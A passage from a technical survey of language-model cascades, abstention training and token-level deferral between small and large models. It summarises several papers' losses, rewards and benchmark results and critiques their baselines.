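where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The part after α · Y is the Brier score, which is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. For instance, a report of 0.7 earns 0.91 if the answer is right and 0.51 if it is wrong.

The first term keeps the model from answering wrongly on purpose. Without it, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 gets an average Brier score of 0.79, but it could get a perfect 1 by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting 0. With the term included and α = 2, the model averages 1.39 if it tries to answer correctly and still gets 1 if it fails on purpose. Che and colleagues prove that any α above 1 removes the incentive to fail.

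With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%, on the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse. The confidence came from a probe, so whether a model could report it in words remains untested. Che and colleagues compared the method with training the model to abstain, but not with semantic entropy or a selector at matched coverage. Their result therefore supports keeping abstention out of the reward, but it doesn't show that a calibration reward beats a strong confidence score on an ordinary model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues treat calibration training as another way to produce the score for a threshold.

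### Where training did better than a threshold

Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested a version of R-Tuning that took its labels from how much the model's own answers to the training questions disagreed. They compared it with a threshold on agreement among ten sampled answers. The R-Tuning version had higher average precision in all 12 comparisons and needed no repeated sampling once trained. But its answers had also become more accurate, and average precision rewards both better answers and better ranking. In the later test at matched coverage, which used newer models, standard R-Tuning did worse than a threshold on semantic entropy.

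A model trained to abstain can also benefit from a threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B. On two of the three datasets, the combination sometimes beat accuracy training with a probe, but only at low coverage, so it might be useful to an operator who can accept a model that answers few questions.

Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that training helps when the model must decide before it answers. They used a measure that balances "solve" and "delegate" decisions. On mathematics, a probe that read only the query scored 0.70 and 0.71 for two sizes of Qwen3, while the models trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.84 and 0.85. As noted earlier, scores computed from finished answers came much closer to the trained model, so the advantage of training seems largest when there is no answer to inspect yet.

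## Training the small model for its place in a cascade

A model that abstains has to be good enough on its own, because no other model answers the queries it declines. In a cascade, the large model answers them, so the small model doesn't need to do well on them. Developers can therefore train the small model to use its limited capacity on the queries it will keep, and train its confidence to separate the queries it can handle from the rest.

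### Leaving out tokens that neither model predicts

Fine-tuning normally raises the probability of every token in a correct reply, given the tokens before it. Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, leave some tokens out. Their loss for a reply is

−Σᵢ mᵢ · log p_S(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

where p_S is the small model's probability. The mask mᵢ is 1 if the correct token yᵢ is the top prediction of the small model, the large model or both, and 0 if both predict something else. Suppose the correct reply to a customer is "Your refund arrives within nine days".

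| Correct token | Small model's prediction | Large model's prediction | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | refund | refund | yes |
| arrives | arrives | comes | yes |
| within | on | within | yes |
| nine | five | three | no |

Nothing in the customer's message reveals that the refund takes nine days, so training on "nine" would mostly teach the model to guess. A second version of the loss uses the same mask and adds distillation, which trains the small model to reproduce the large model's probabilities for all possible tokens.

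The mask only partly fits the idea that the small model should leave hard material to the large one. Under that idea, the small model would skip "within", which only the large model gets right, but the loss keeps that token. It drops "nine", where calling the large model would not help. The loss also has no penalty for calling the large model and no deferral rule. Wang and colleagues describe the method as data filtering, and a mask based only on the large model's predictions worked nearly as well. A mask based only on the small model's predictions trained very slowly because it leaves out everything the small model has yet to learn.

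The experiments used two of Google's PaLM-2 models, Gecko as the small model and Otter as the large one. Every cascade deferred to Otter when the average log-probability of Gecko's answer fell below a threshold. Only Gecko's training differed, so the comparison directly tests whether training adds anything to the threshold.

Training the small model for its place in a cascade saved computation on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, but the paper gives two different figures for the savings. A chart's caption reports 50% less computation at 86% accuracy, with 13% fewer deferrals, while the main text reports 13% less computation at 87% accuracy. The deferral rate may have fallen by 13 percentage points, for example from 26% to 13%, which would halve the calls to the large model. The caption and the text also both report a 2-point gain in accuracy, but the caption gives it for a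 budget of 5 billion operations per token and the text for 2 billion. The curves clearly show an improvement, but the 50% figure needs confirmation.

The gain came from the cases that Gecko answered without deferring. On one reading-comprehension task, the new Gecko was more accurate even when it answered everything. On another, the two versions were equally accurate without deferral, and the new one moved ahead only once the cascade began to defer, so its confidence had become better at identifying its correct answers. Only this second kind of gain depends on having a cascade. On translation, most of the benefit came from Gecko's higher accuracy without deferral, and the cascade gained less than on classification. On some harder tasks, where the mask removes more tokens, Gecko became worse on its own.

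Wang and colleagues also compared their method with two post-hoc rules, but neither was a strong baseline. One used only the lowest token probability. The other took as input a list of token scores padded with zeros to 2,048 entries, and Gupta and colleagues had found that padded lists often work poorly. The results therefore show that cascade-aware training beats an average-probability threshold on an ordinary model, but they don't show that it beats a good learned rule.

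### Training the confidence itself

A threshold works only if confidence scores differ between right and wrong answers, which is not always true of small models. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), average token entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was close to zero for right and wrong answers alike. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, built cascades from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini models to grade 2,100 decisions from students' maths conversations. Two of the small models gave confidence scores that varied usefully, and their cascades had no detectable loss of agreement with human graders compared with the large model. The third gave nearly the same confidence every time, and no threshold could bring its cascade up to the large model's level of agreement.

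Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, try to fix this with a loss called Gatekeeper. They first fine-tune the small model in the ordinary way, then train it further on

α · (loss on tokens it predicts correctly) + (1 − α) · (distance from uniform on tokens it predicts wrongly).

The first part is the usual loss, which makes correct predictions more confident. The second pushes the model towards giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. In the refund example, Gatekeeper would make the small model less certain at "within", whereas cascade-aware training would teach it to predict that word. After training, the cascade defers answers with high average entropy.

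Lowering the weight α makes the confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlap less, but the small model also gets fewer answers right. Rabanser and colleagues found this pattern with image classifiers and with Gemma 2B deferring to Gemma 7B on science, general-knowledge and maths questions. On two sets of science questions, they report deferral scores 7 and 10 times those of the untuned model. Simply telling the model to express low confidence, or to answer "N" when unsure, did not reliably help.

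The deferral score measures what share of the possible improvement over random deferral a rule achieves. Both ends of that scale depend on the small model's accuracy, so a model can score higher while the cascade gets worse. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-10, with the confidence threshold fixed at 0.7.

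| α | Deferral score | Cascade accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.861 | 58.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.743 | 90.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.686 | 92.2% |

The setting with the best deferral score has by far the lowest accuracy. The share of deferred images probably differed between settings, which may explain part of the gap. But the most accurate setting scored only 0.686 on deferral, compared with 0.674 for the small model before tuning, so the tuning barely changed which images were worth deferring.

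When Mitra and colleagues then added noise to the images, the deferral score fell from 0.686 to about 0.35, although the large model was still much more accurate than the small one. When the images instead got worse gradually, the small model became more confident, and the share of images the cascade deferred fell from 51% to between 34% and 39%. The researchers did not run the untuned model through the same tests, so Gatekeeper may not be the cause, but an operator can't assume that trained confidence will stay reliable when the queries change.

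Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they compared Gatekeeper mainly with one untuned model. They did not test a probe or a learned post-hoc rule, neither of which would change the small model's answers. Another option is recalibration, which *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) used in cascades of an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Calibrated confidence beat raw confidence on all five datasets, and neither model needed retraining.

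Gatekeeper reports some evidence on open-ended text. Gemini judged whether each image caption meant the same as a reference caption, and the tuned model's confidence tracked those judgements more closely than the untuned model's did. Errors in Gemini's judgements limit how much this result can show.

### Learning to solve a problem or call for help

Unlike these two losses, the reward that Fang and colleagues use depends on what happens after a deferral, because it credits the small model when the cloud model it calls gets the answer right. Most reinforcement-learning routers choose among models that were trained separately, according to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026). Fang and colleagues instead train one model both to solve problems and to decide when to call the cloud model.

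The small model starts working on a problem and ends with either an answer or a request for help. A correct answer of its own earns 1. A request earns a smaller amount, R, if the cloud model then answers correctly. Everything else earns 0. Fang and colleagues set R to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B, and limit calls to 30% of queries. Each training step works as follows:

1. The small model writes eight replies to each problem in a batch.
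2. If any reply asks for help, the system calls the cloud model once and uses its answer for every such reply. It also stores the answer for later steps.
3. Each reply receives its reward, minus the average reward of the eight.
4. The system keeps problems that the small model solved at least once. For every 70 of these, it adds up to 30 that the small model never solved but the cloud model did. It discards the rest.
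5. The update makes replies with above-average rewards more likely.

Without the filtering in step 4, training tends to collapse. Asking for help is much easier to learn than solving a problem, and a model that asks more often produces fewer attempts to learn from. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the same feedback loop in a model that chooses how long to reason. An option with a slight advantage appears more often in the samples, so training reinforces it more often, until the alternatives disappear.

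GRPO makes this worse because, as with the rewards for abstaining, dividing by the standard deviation hides how large a reward is. If only one reply in eight earns anything, a successful call gets the same score as a solved problem, even if R is only 0.25. In a test on number puzzles, a model trained this way ended up calling the cloud every time. A variant without the division ended up calling it on about 60% of maths problems, still twice the limit.

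The filter brings the rate of help requests close to the limit. Versions of Qwen trained for limits of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% asked for help on 21%, 29%, 44% and 54% of problems. The reward still matters, because with R = 1 the model stopped solving problems and always asked for help. But changing the rate properly requires retraining the model, as with trained abstention.

### What the two rewards teach the model

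Leaving the limit aside, the rewards imply a deferral rule. If the small model is right with probability p₁ and the cloud model with probability p₂, answering earns p₁ on average and calling earns R · p₂. The model should therefore call when

p₁ / p₂ < R.

The optimal rule from the section on the deferral loss calls the large model when p₂ − p₁ > c. The table compares the two rules on three invented queries, with R = 0.3 and c = 0.4.

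| Query | p₁ | p₂ | Ratio, p₁/p₂ | Gain, p₂ − p₁ | Trained by reward | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.08 | answer | answer |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.65 | answer | call |
| Very hard | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | call | answer |

Both rules send one query to the cloud. The optimal rule sends the medium query, for an average accuracy of 63%, while the reward leads to sending the very hard query, for an average of 47%. Changing R doesn't help, because the very hard query has the lowest ratio and so is always sent first.

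The problem is that the reward doesn't penalize failed calls. The ratio rule can be rewritten as p₂ − p₁ > (1 − R) · p₂, so the gain in success probability needed to justify a call shrinks as the cloud model becomes less likely to succeed. Fang and colleagues' theoretical justification starts from a fixed penalty γ on every call. That would give a reward of 1 − γ for a successful call and −γ for a failed one, which leads to the optimal rule with c = γ, but the reward they actually use gives 0 for a failed call.

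Correcting the reward would not be enough, because the filter discards problems that neither model solves, and those are the problems on which a penalty for failed calls would train the small model not to call the large one.

*Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) describes another reward, with a bonus for a correct local answer and a penalty for every call to the cloud model. Taken literally, this makes calling worse than guessing with no chance of being right, because a wrong local answer isn't penalized. The reward also needs to give credit for the cloud model's correct answers.

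In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the fault in the ratio rule probably did little harm. Their cloud model, DeepSeek-R1, was right on 98.4% of the main test problems. When p₂ is nearly constant, both rules reduce to a threshold on p₁. The difference would matter more in a cascade whose large model also fails on many of the hardest queries.

### Results with calls capped at 30%

Fang and colleagues trained both small models on competition mathematics and tested them on five sets of maths problems. The table gives average accuracy. The system returned any requests beyond the 30% cap to the small model.

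| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 43.7% | 37.3% |
| Random calls | 58.2% | 53.0% |
| Separate router | 60.8% | 54.1% |
| Joint training | 66.7% | 61.7% |
| Cloud model only | 93.8% | 93.8% |

The separate router was a text classifier whose only input was the problem. It did well on its training data but transferred poorly, and for Llama it did worse than random calls on one test set. A router that reasons before choosing did better, with 61.9% and 56.8%, but still trailed joint training by nearly 5 points.

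Joint training has an advantage over both routers because the small model works on a problem before deciding whether to ask for help. On the main test set, Qwen wrote 185 words on average before asking, and almost never asked within the first 30. The fair comparison is therefore with a small model trained only to solve problems, which defers when its confidence in a finished answer falls below a threshold. Neither the main results nor the appendices include this comparison.

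The closest baseline is AutoMix, in which the small model checks its own answer before the system decides whether to call the cloud. It averaged 47.4% with Qwen and 44.2% with Llama, well below the scores from random calls. Fang and colleagues do not report how often AutoMix called the cloud. It probably made few calls, since it scored only 3.7 points more than Qwen alone, so the comparison is weak evidence about thresholds at a 30% call rate.

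We can estimate how good a confidence threshold would have to be to match joint training. On the main test set, Qwen trained only to solve problems gets 56.1% right, and joint training reaches 80.4% when it calls the larger model on 30% of problems. At the same call rate, a threshold would have to defer a set of problems of which the small model solves only about one in six. If confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, this requires an AUROC of about 0.86. In Pishehvar and colleagues' test on school mathematics, semantic entropy just reached that level, but token confidence fell far short. A threshold on semantic entropy might therefore match joint training, but one on token confidence probably would not.

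So the results show that joint training beats random calls and routers that read only the problem, but not that the small model had to learn the decision during training. Joint training does have a practical advantage that accuracy leaves out. Llama's replies averaged 205 tokens when it asked for help and 430 when it solved the problem, so it often stopped early, while a threshold has to wait for the full answer. (The section on deferring partway through a long solution or task covers when to stop.)

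The learned decisions also worked nearly as well when a somewhat weaker cloud model replaced DeepSeek-R1, with average accuracy falling from 66.7% to 66.1%. But the replacement still solved 91.6% of the problems on its own, so this was a weak test of whether the small model's decisions account for the cloud model's weaknesses.

### Learning from past deferrals

In an ordinary cascade, the small model learns nothing from the large model's answers to deferred queries, so a repeated query requires another paid call to the large model. *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams* (2024) instead updates the small models and the deferral rules as queries arrive, using the large model's answers as labels. This needs no human labelling, but the small models also learn the large model's mistakes.

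*From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the small model's weights unchanged. When the large model takes over a query, it also writes a strategy with general advice for solving similar problems. The system stores the strategy with the query and its answer. For each new query, it finds the two most similar past queries and adds their strategies to the small model's prompt. The small model then answers, and the system keeps the answer if the small model's confidence passes the usual threshold. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents, retrieving the large model's demonstrations at each step and calling the large model when the small one's samples disagree.

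Wu, Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo as the small model and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the large one. They compared the system with a cascade that had the same kind of calibrated threshold but no strategies.

| Questions | Accuracy, threshold only | Accuracy, with strategies | Calls, threshold only | Calls, with strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic (maths) | 66.0% | 70.4% | 59.4% | 30.8% |
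| GSM-Plus (maths) | 52.8% | 58.3% | 46.3% | 32.4% |
| MetaMath (maths) | 65.2% | 71.6% | 49.3% | 23.7% |
| NASA history | 71.9% | 72.6% | 26.7% | 22.5% |

The method suits the three maths sets because they contain many variations on the same problems. The gains were small on the history questions, which don't have this kind of repetition. Customer service probably falls in between, since many customers ask about late refunds but their orders differ.

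When Wu, Wu and colleagues left out the strategies and gave the small model only the similar questions and their answers, it called the large model on 65% of the history questions instead of 23%. On the maths sets, randomly chosen strategies helped less than relevant ones.

Longer prompts more than doubled the tokens that the small model processed. Total fees still fell by 16% on the history questions and by 30% to 52% on the maths, because the large model's tokens cost more. An operator whose two models are closer in price would save less.

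The small model behind these savings was weak. GPT-3.5-turbo alone solved only 13% of the GSM-Symbolic problems, and on two of the maths datasets the threshold allowed up to 60% of its non-deferred answers to be wrong. On GSM-Plus, the cascade with strategies was right 58.3% of the time, while the large model alone reached 73.6%.

Wu, Wu and colleagues prove that strategies tighten the bound on the small model's error rate at a fixed threshold, but they assume that strategies reduce the number of wrong answers the small model keeps. A bad strategy could increase that number, and the system stores strategies automatically whenever the large model is confident enough. The small model's prompts also change as the collection of strategies grows, so an operator who relies on the bound should recalibrate the threshold on recent queries.

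## Handing over single tokens or spans during decoding

Deferring a whole query is wasteful if the small model's reply would contain only one mistake, because the large model also writes the text that the small model would have got right. A system can instead hand over just the part that the small model is likely to get wrong. Rayan and Tewari point out that this can also reduce later calls to the large model, since a correct token from it may prevent further mistakes by the small one.

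Suppose a customer asks whether they can fly with a spare battery. The small model can produce the wording of the answer, "You can carry batteries of up to 100 watt-hours in your cabin bag", but has low confidence in the limit. The table shows each model's top choice at four points in the sentence, with invented probabilities.

| Next word | Small model | Large model | Difference | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
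| can | can, 0.90 | can, 0.92 | 0.02 | small |
| carry | carry, 0.35 | take, 0.40 | 0.05 | small |
| 100 | 200, 0.40 | 100, 0.95 | 0.55 | large |
| watt-hours | watt-hours, 0.97 | watt-hours, 0.99 | 0.02 | small |

### The token-level rule

The optimal rule for whole queries, which compares the two models' chances of being right, carries over to single tokens, with c now the cost of a call for one token. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*, estimate each chance by the probability that the model gives to its own top choice. If p_S and p_L are the small and the large model's probabilities for the next token, the system defers when

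max p_L − max p_S > c.

With c = 0.2, only "100" goes to the large model. A threshold on the small model's confidence would defer "carry" (0.35) before the wrong number (0.40), even though the two models differ only in wording on "carry".

However, a system can't apply the rule directly, because calculating p_L requires running the large model at every token. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore treat the rule as an oracle that shows how much a plain threshold could improve.

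### How speculative cascades get round this

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model without changing the distribution of its output. A small model drafts a few tokens, say five, and the large model then calculates its probabilities at all five positions in a single pass, which takes much less time than generating five tokens one after another. The system keeps a drafted token v with probability min(1, p_L(v) / p_S(v)), where p_L and p_S are the probabilities under the large and small models. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives more probability than the small one.

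In the example, if the large model gives "200" a probability of 0.02, the system keeps that draft only 5% of the time. If the large model gives "carry" a probability of 0.30, the system rejects it 14% of the time, although nothing is wrong with the word.

A speculative cascade changes what the system checks the draft against. The system keeps the draft where the deferral rule favours the small model and applies the usual test where it favours the large one. The rule can use both models' probabilities because the large model has already calculated its own for the whole draft.

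The cost of deferring also changes. The large model runs on every draft anyway, so deferring wastes time only if it leads to a rejection. The chance of that is D, the sum of p_L(v) − p_S(v) over all tokens where this difference is positive. The best rule is therefore to defer when

max p_L − max p_S > c · D.

If the small model gives "100" a probability of 0.20, D is 0.75 at that position and the gain has to exceed 0.15, which it does. At "carry", D might be 0.10. A rejection is then unlikely, so the gain only has to exceed 0.02. The gain is 0.05, so the system now defers there too.

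Narasimhan and colleagues tested this with T5 models of 77 million and 3 billion parameters. The table shows each method's speed as a multiple of the large model's speed when the method matched that model's quality. A number below 1 means the method was slower.

| Method | Translation | Summaries (XSum) | Summaries (CNN/DM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer cascade, confidence threshold | 2.46 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
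| Token cascade, confidence threshold | 1.46 | 0.82 | 1.51 |
| Speculative decoding, approximate version | 2.17 | 1.28 | 2.07 |
| Speculative cascade, confidence threshold | 2.01 | 1.28 | 1.97 |
| Speculative cascade, rule above | 2.61 | 1.34 | 2.21 |

The plain token cascade calls the large model separately for each deferred token, which made it slower than the large model alone on XSum. Applying the same threshold speculatively solved that problem, and the better rule brought a further gain on all three tasks. On translation, though, deferring whole answers was nearly as fast as the best method.

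The rule compares the models' top choices, but the small model may draft a different token when it samples. A variant keeps a drafted token if the large model gives it nearly as much probability as the token it ranks highest. This variant worked best with the newer Gemma models, where the small model's confidence was probably less reliable.

Speculative cascades save time, but the large model still has to process every drafted token. They suit an operator who runs both models on the same machines, but not a phone user who pays for each call to a cloud model.

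### Co-LLM: learning the choice as a hidden variable

If the large model runs only occasionally, something else has to predict where it will help. Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, trained a small model to do this with a method called Co-LLM. Co-LLM treats the choice of which model writes each token as a hidden variable, so no one has to label it. The method trains the pair to give the correct text a high probability, whichever model writes it.

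Let d be the probability of deferring the next token. The probability of the correct token y is then

P(y) = (1 − d) · p_S(y) + d · p_L(y).

Summing over the hidden choice in this way gives the marginal likelihood P(y), and the training loss is the sum of −log P(y) over all tokens. At the token "100", p_S is 0.20 and p_L is 0.95, so P(y) rises from 0.20 to 0.95 as d goes from 0 to 1, and training pushes d up.

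The loss also affects what the small model learns. Its gradient for a token is weighted by (1 − d) · p_S(y) / P(y). With d = 0.9, this weight is about 0.02 at "100", so training barely pushes the small model to memorise the limit. This is fully team-level training, because the answering model and the deferral rule adapt to each other.

However, the loss doesn't penalize calls to the large model, so training still pushes d up slightly at "watt-hours", where the large model is better by only 0.02. The developer accounts for the cost of these calls later, when choosing how large d must be before the system defers.

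The deferral head has a single layer. It multiplies the small model's last internal state by a vector of weights and turns the result into a probability. The procedure is as follows:

1. Mark each training token with 1 if the large model's top choice is correct and the small model's is not, and with 0 otherwise.
2. Fit the head to these marks while the small model stays fixed.
3. Train the head and the small model together on the marginal likelihood, so that the decisions can move away from the marks.
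4. Choose the threshold for d on a small validation set, separately for each task.

The large model stays unchanged throughout. Training needs only its probabilities for the correct tokens.

Shen and colleagues paired Llama models of 7 and 70 billion parameters. The fixed-label baseline used the marks from step 1 throughout training. AlpacaEval is a win rate judged by GPT-4, and the BioASQ column averages four measures on medical questions.

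| System | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MATH | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, fine-tuned | 69.3 | 34.5 | 7.6 | 33.0 |
| More confident model writes each token | 64.1 | 38.0 | 8.1 | 35.6 |
| Fixed deferral labels | 56.7 | 40.0 | 12.3 | 33.7 |
| Co-LLM | 71.9 | 45.0 | 15.1 | 36.5 |
| Large model, fine-tuned | 78.6 | 52.5 | 11.7 | 35.5 |

Co-LLM beat fixed labels on all four tests. Its 5-point lead on GSM8K amounts to only ten problems out of 200, but the consistent direction across the tests makes the advantage credible. With the large model switched off, Co-LLM's small model scored 33.0% on GSM8K, so nearly all of the gain there came from the tokens deferred to the large model.

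The second row shows the token-level rule with c = 0, which did worse than the learned head even though it runs both models at every step. This is likely because the large model was not fine-tuned for these tasks, so its confidence was not comparable with the small model's.

More deferral was not always better. Asked for a³ · a² with a = 5, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model answered 125. When a mathematics model wrote 40% of the tokens, the two models together produced the correct answer, 3,125. The mathematics model alone gave no useful answer, because it had not learned to follow the instructions. These models date from 2023, and current large models rarely have trouble following instructions, so part of Co-LLM's gain may not carry over to them.

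### Other ways to learn which tokens matter

Rayan and Tewari train a deferral rule around a fixed small model. For each token, the rule outputs a score r and defers if r is zero or more. The training loss is

ℓ · log(1 + e^(−r)) + c · log(1 + e^r),

where ℓ is the small model's loss on that token and c the cost of asking the expert. If the small model is wrong 60% of the time and c is 0.25, the best score is log(0.60 / 0.25), or about 0.88, so the system defers. With a constant c, this amounts to a threshold on the small model's error rate, but c can also include the expert's own errors.

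Some experts can't supply single tokens. A solver for travelling-salesman routes, for example, can't add one city at a time, but it can complete a partial route. For such experts, the deferral rule picks one position from which the expert takes over. Rayan and Tewari report that this gives better trade-offs between cost and accuracy than deferring the whole output, both on travelling-salesman routes and on news summaries.

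A token that looks harmless can still lead to a wrong answer. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CITER*, therefore use the final outcome for part of their training signal. They label each token as follows:

1. If the small model's token matches the reference answer, the label is "small".
2. If only the large model's token matches, the label is "large".
3. If neither matches, the small model's token goes in and the system finishes the answer. The label is "small" if the final answer is correct and "large" if it is not.

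Zheng and colleagues present this as reinforcement learning, although the router ends up fitting labels, and the final outcome decides the labels of only the 10% to 20% of tokens that neither model predicts. Even so, the full method used up to 42% less computation than a version that labelled all of those tokens "small", and up to 27% less than Co-LLM, while matching the accuracy of both. One weakness is that the third step never checks whether the large model would have led to a correct answer.

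The second step has a different problem. If the reference answer says "take" and the small model writes "carry", CITER may label the token "large" only because the wording differs. Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, avoid this by calling the large model only for tokens that change the reasoning. They start from the large model's own solutions and find the places where the small model would have chosen a different token. The large model then finishes the sentence from each of the two tokens, and a third model judges whether the meaning differs, as it would with a wrong digit in a calculation but not with "Let us" in place of "Let's".

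Fu and colleagues compared the choices of two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, on 7.6 million tokens. The small model's choice differed from the large model's at 10.8% of tokens, but changed the meaning at only 4.9% of all tokens. They trained a small network to detect these changes in meaning from the small model's output alone, so that the large model could replace those tokens. The system reached 55% accuracy on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. A router trained to call the large model for every difference reached only 40%, although it called the large model slightly more often.

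The small model in *RelayLLM*, published in January 2026, learns in two stages to write its commands for help, including how many tokens to request. Supervised training first teaches it the format, using its own replies with commands inserted at random. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers and deducts the share of tokens that the large model wrote. In the fuller version, the reward for each reply depends on the other replies to the same question:

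- If some reply is correct without help, unaided correct replies earn 1.5.
- If only replies with help are correct, replies that did not ask lose 1 point.
- If every reply is wrong, those that asked for help earn a small reward.

The last reward looks odd because it is given for calls that failed. Training limits the harm by excluding questions that the large model usually gets wrong. Removing this reward lowered accuracy from 49.5% to 47.6%.

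The table compares the three methods. The CITER figures come from a later test in *RelayLLM*, with the same pair of models and the same six sets of mathematics problems. R2R's figures are averages over mathematics, programming and science questions.

| Method | Training signal | Tokens from large model | Small model alone | System | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITER | Reference tokens, final answer if both miss | 1.3% | 42.5% | 46.8% | 54.1% |
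| R2R | Whether the token changes the sentence's meaning | 11–15% | 10% | 46% | 50% |
| RelayLLM | Correct final answer, minus share of large-model tokens | 1.1% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 54.1% |

The fair baseline for RelayLLM is a small model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which scored 44.1%. When the researchers blocked all calls to the helper, RelayLLM's small model averaged about the same, so its extra 5.4 points depended on help with 1% of the tokens. But even a helper with 0.6 billion parameters, weaker than the small model itself, did better than no helper. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the small model having adapted to interruptions during training, rather than from the helper's greater ability.

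Learning how many tokens to request mattered less. A version with requests fixed at 20 tokens scored 49.4% with 1.3% of tokens from the large model, and one with requests fixed at 500 scored 51.2% with 5.4%.

### Choosing a token that the small model can use

These methods mostly assume that the large model should produce its most likely output once the system defers to it. Two papers from 2026 question this assumption.

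In *Select to Think*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the 1% of positions where the predictions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model differed most. The small model's top choice matched the large model's only 30% of the time, but its top eight candidates included the large model's choice 95% of the time. In the battery example, "100" was the small model's second choice. The large model may therefore only need to select from a short list of the small model's candidates.

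Letting the large model pick from the small model's candidate tokens worked as well as letting it write the token freely. On four sets of mathematics problems, the small model averaged 36.9% alone, 55.8% when the large model picked from its candidates, and 55.7% when the large model wrote the token.

Ye and colleagues then trained the small model to imitate these selections, so the large model was no longer needed. The trained small model picked the same candidate as the large model about two thirds of the time and averaged 45.8%. That is slightly better than a majority vote over eight sampled answers, with about an eighth of the computation. Operators who can retrain the small model may benefit more from the large model this way than by calling it during every conversation.

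*Select to Think* still treats the large model's choice as correct. Li, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) argue in *FutureBridge* that a token can suit the large model but not the small one. For example, the large model may skip a derivation step that the small model needs to write out.

FutureBridge pools the top eight candidates from each model and asks which one the small model can best continue from. In training, the large model first writes a solution, and the method uses it only if the final answer is correct. It then swaps each candidate into the current position, leaves the next H tokens of the solution, f₁ … f_H, unchanged, and calculates

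(1/H) · Σₕ log p_S(f_h | text so far, candidate, f₁ … f_{h−1}).

A high score means that the small model assigns high probability to the correct continuation after that candidate. Li and colleagues used H = 64 and trained a scorer to predict the ranking without seeing the continuation. At inference, the large model only supplies candidates, the scorer picks one, and the small model continues from there.

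FutureBridge, using models of 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, averaged 50.4% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 37.3% for the small model alone. With the same candidate tokens and positions, ranking by the large model's probabilities gave 47.2%, and ranking with a scorer trained to imitate those probabilities gave 46.7%. These lower scores support the claim that the token the large model rates most probable is not always the best one to insert.

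FutureBridge inserted about five tokens per problem, yet it beat a system that averaged 48.4% by having the large model take over at the first difficult position and finish the solution. This result is hard to explain and needs replication, because it would be surprising if a few well-chosen tokens helped more than having the stronger model write the rest of the solution.

### What switching costs

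The share of tokens that the large model generates understates how much computation these methods use. Before the large model can generate token 900 of an answer, it has to process the previous 899. It can store its intermediate results, as in CITER, so that it processes each token only once. But if it is called near the end of the answer, it will have processed nearly all of it, even if it generated only 1%. The saving is mostly in time, because processing many tokens in parallel is faster than generating them one after another.

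Fu and colleagues say that R2R uses an average of 5.6 billion parameters per token, but this counts the large model only for the tokens it writes. Their headline speed-up of 2.8 times is measured in tokens per second, but R2R's answers were longer, so it solved AIME problems only 2.3 times faster, in 218 seconds each instead of 498. The better of two speculative decoding methods took 244 seconds and should in theory reproduce the large model's answers exactly. R2R's advantage over that method is small when a machine handles one query at a time. It may be larger on busy servers, where Fu and colleagues found that speculative decoding slowed down considerably.

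Other timings are less favourable. FutureBridge made 4.8 calls per problem and took 3.3 times as long as the small model alone. *Select to Think* took 40.5 seconds per problem on MATH when the large model picked the tokens, compared with 31.9 seconds for the large model alone, probably because it runs both models at every step to find where they disagree most. The version without the large model took 10.2 seconds.

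An operator who calls the large model through an API may have to pay for the context again with each call. Suppose a query has 200 tokens, the answer has 1,000, and an input token costs one unit and an output token five. Using the large model alone costs 5,200 units. Four evenly spaced calls for five tokens each cost 2,900 units, a saving of 44%, although the large model writes only 2% of the answer. Nine calls cost about 6,500 units, more than using the large model alone. Discounts for repeated context would reduce the cost of these calls, but a few long spans are still cheaper than many single tokens.

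The two models also need compatible vocabularies. If one model treats "watt-hours" as a single token and the other splits it into three, the system can't compare their probabilities directly. FutureBridge requires both models to tokenize text the same way, and most of the experiments described here pair models from one family. RelayLLM exchanges ordinary text, so it could in principle combine unrelated models, though its experiments also use a matching pair.

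The methods also differ in what they need from the large model. RelayLLM needs only a continuation of the text. *Select to Think* and FutureBridge need probabilities or a list of likely tokens, and speculative cascades need the full set of probabilities at every drafted position. A commercial API may not provide these.

### Learned triggers and the entropy threshold

The simplest trigger for calling the large model is high entropy in the small model's next-token probabilities. In their main comparisons, none of these papers tests a learned trigger against an entropy threshold with both using the large model for the same share of tokens.

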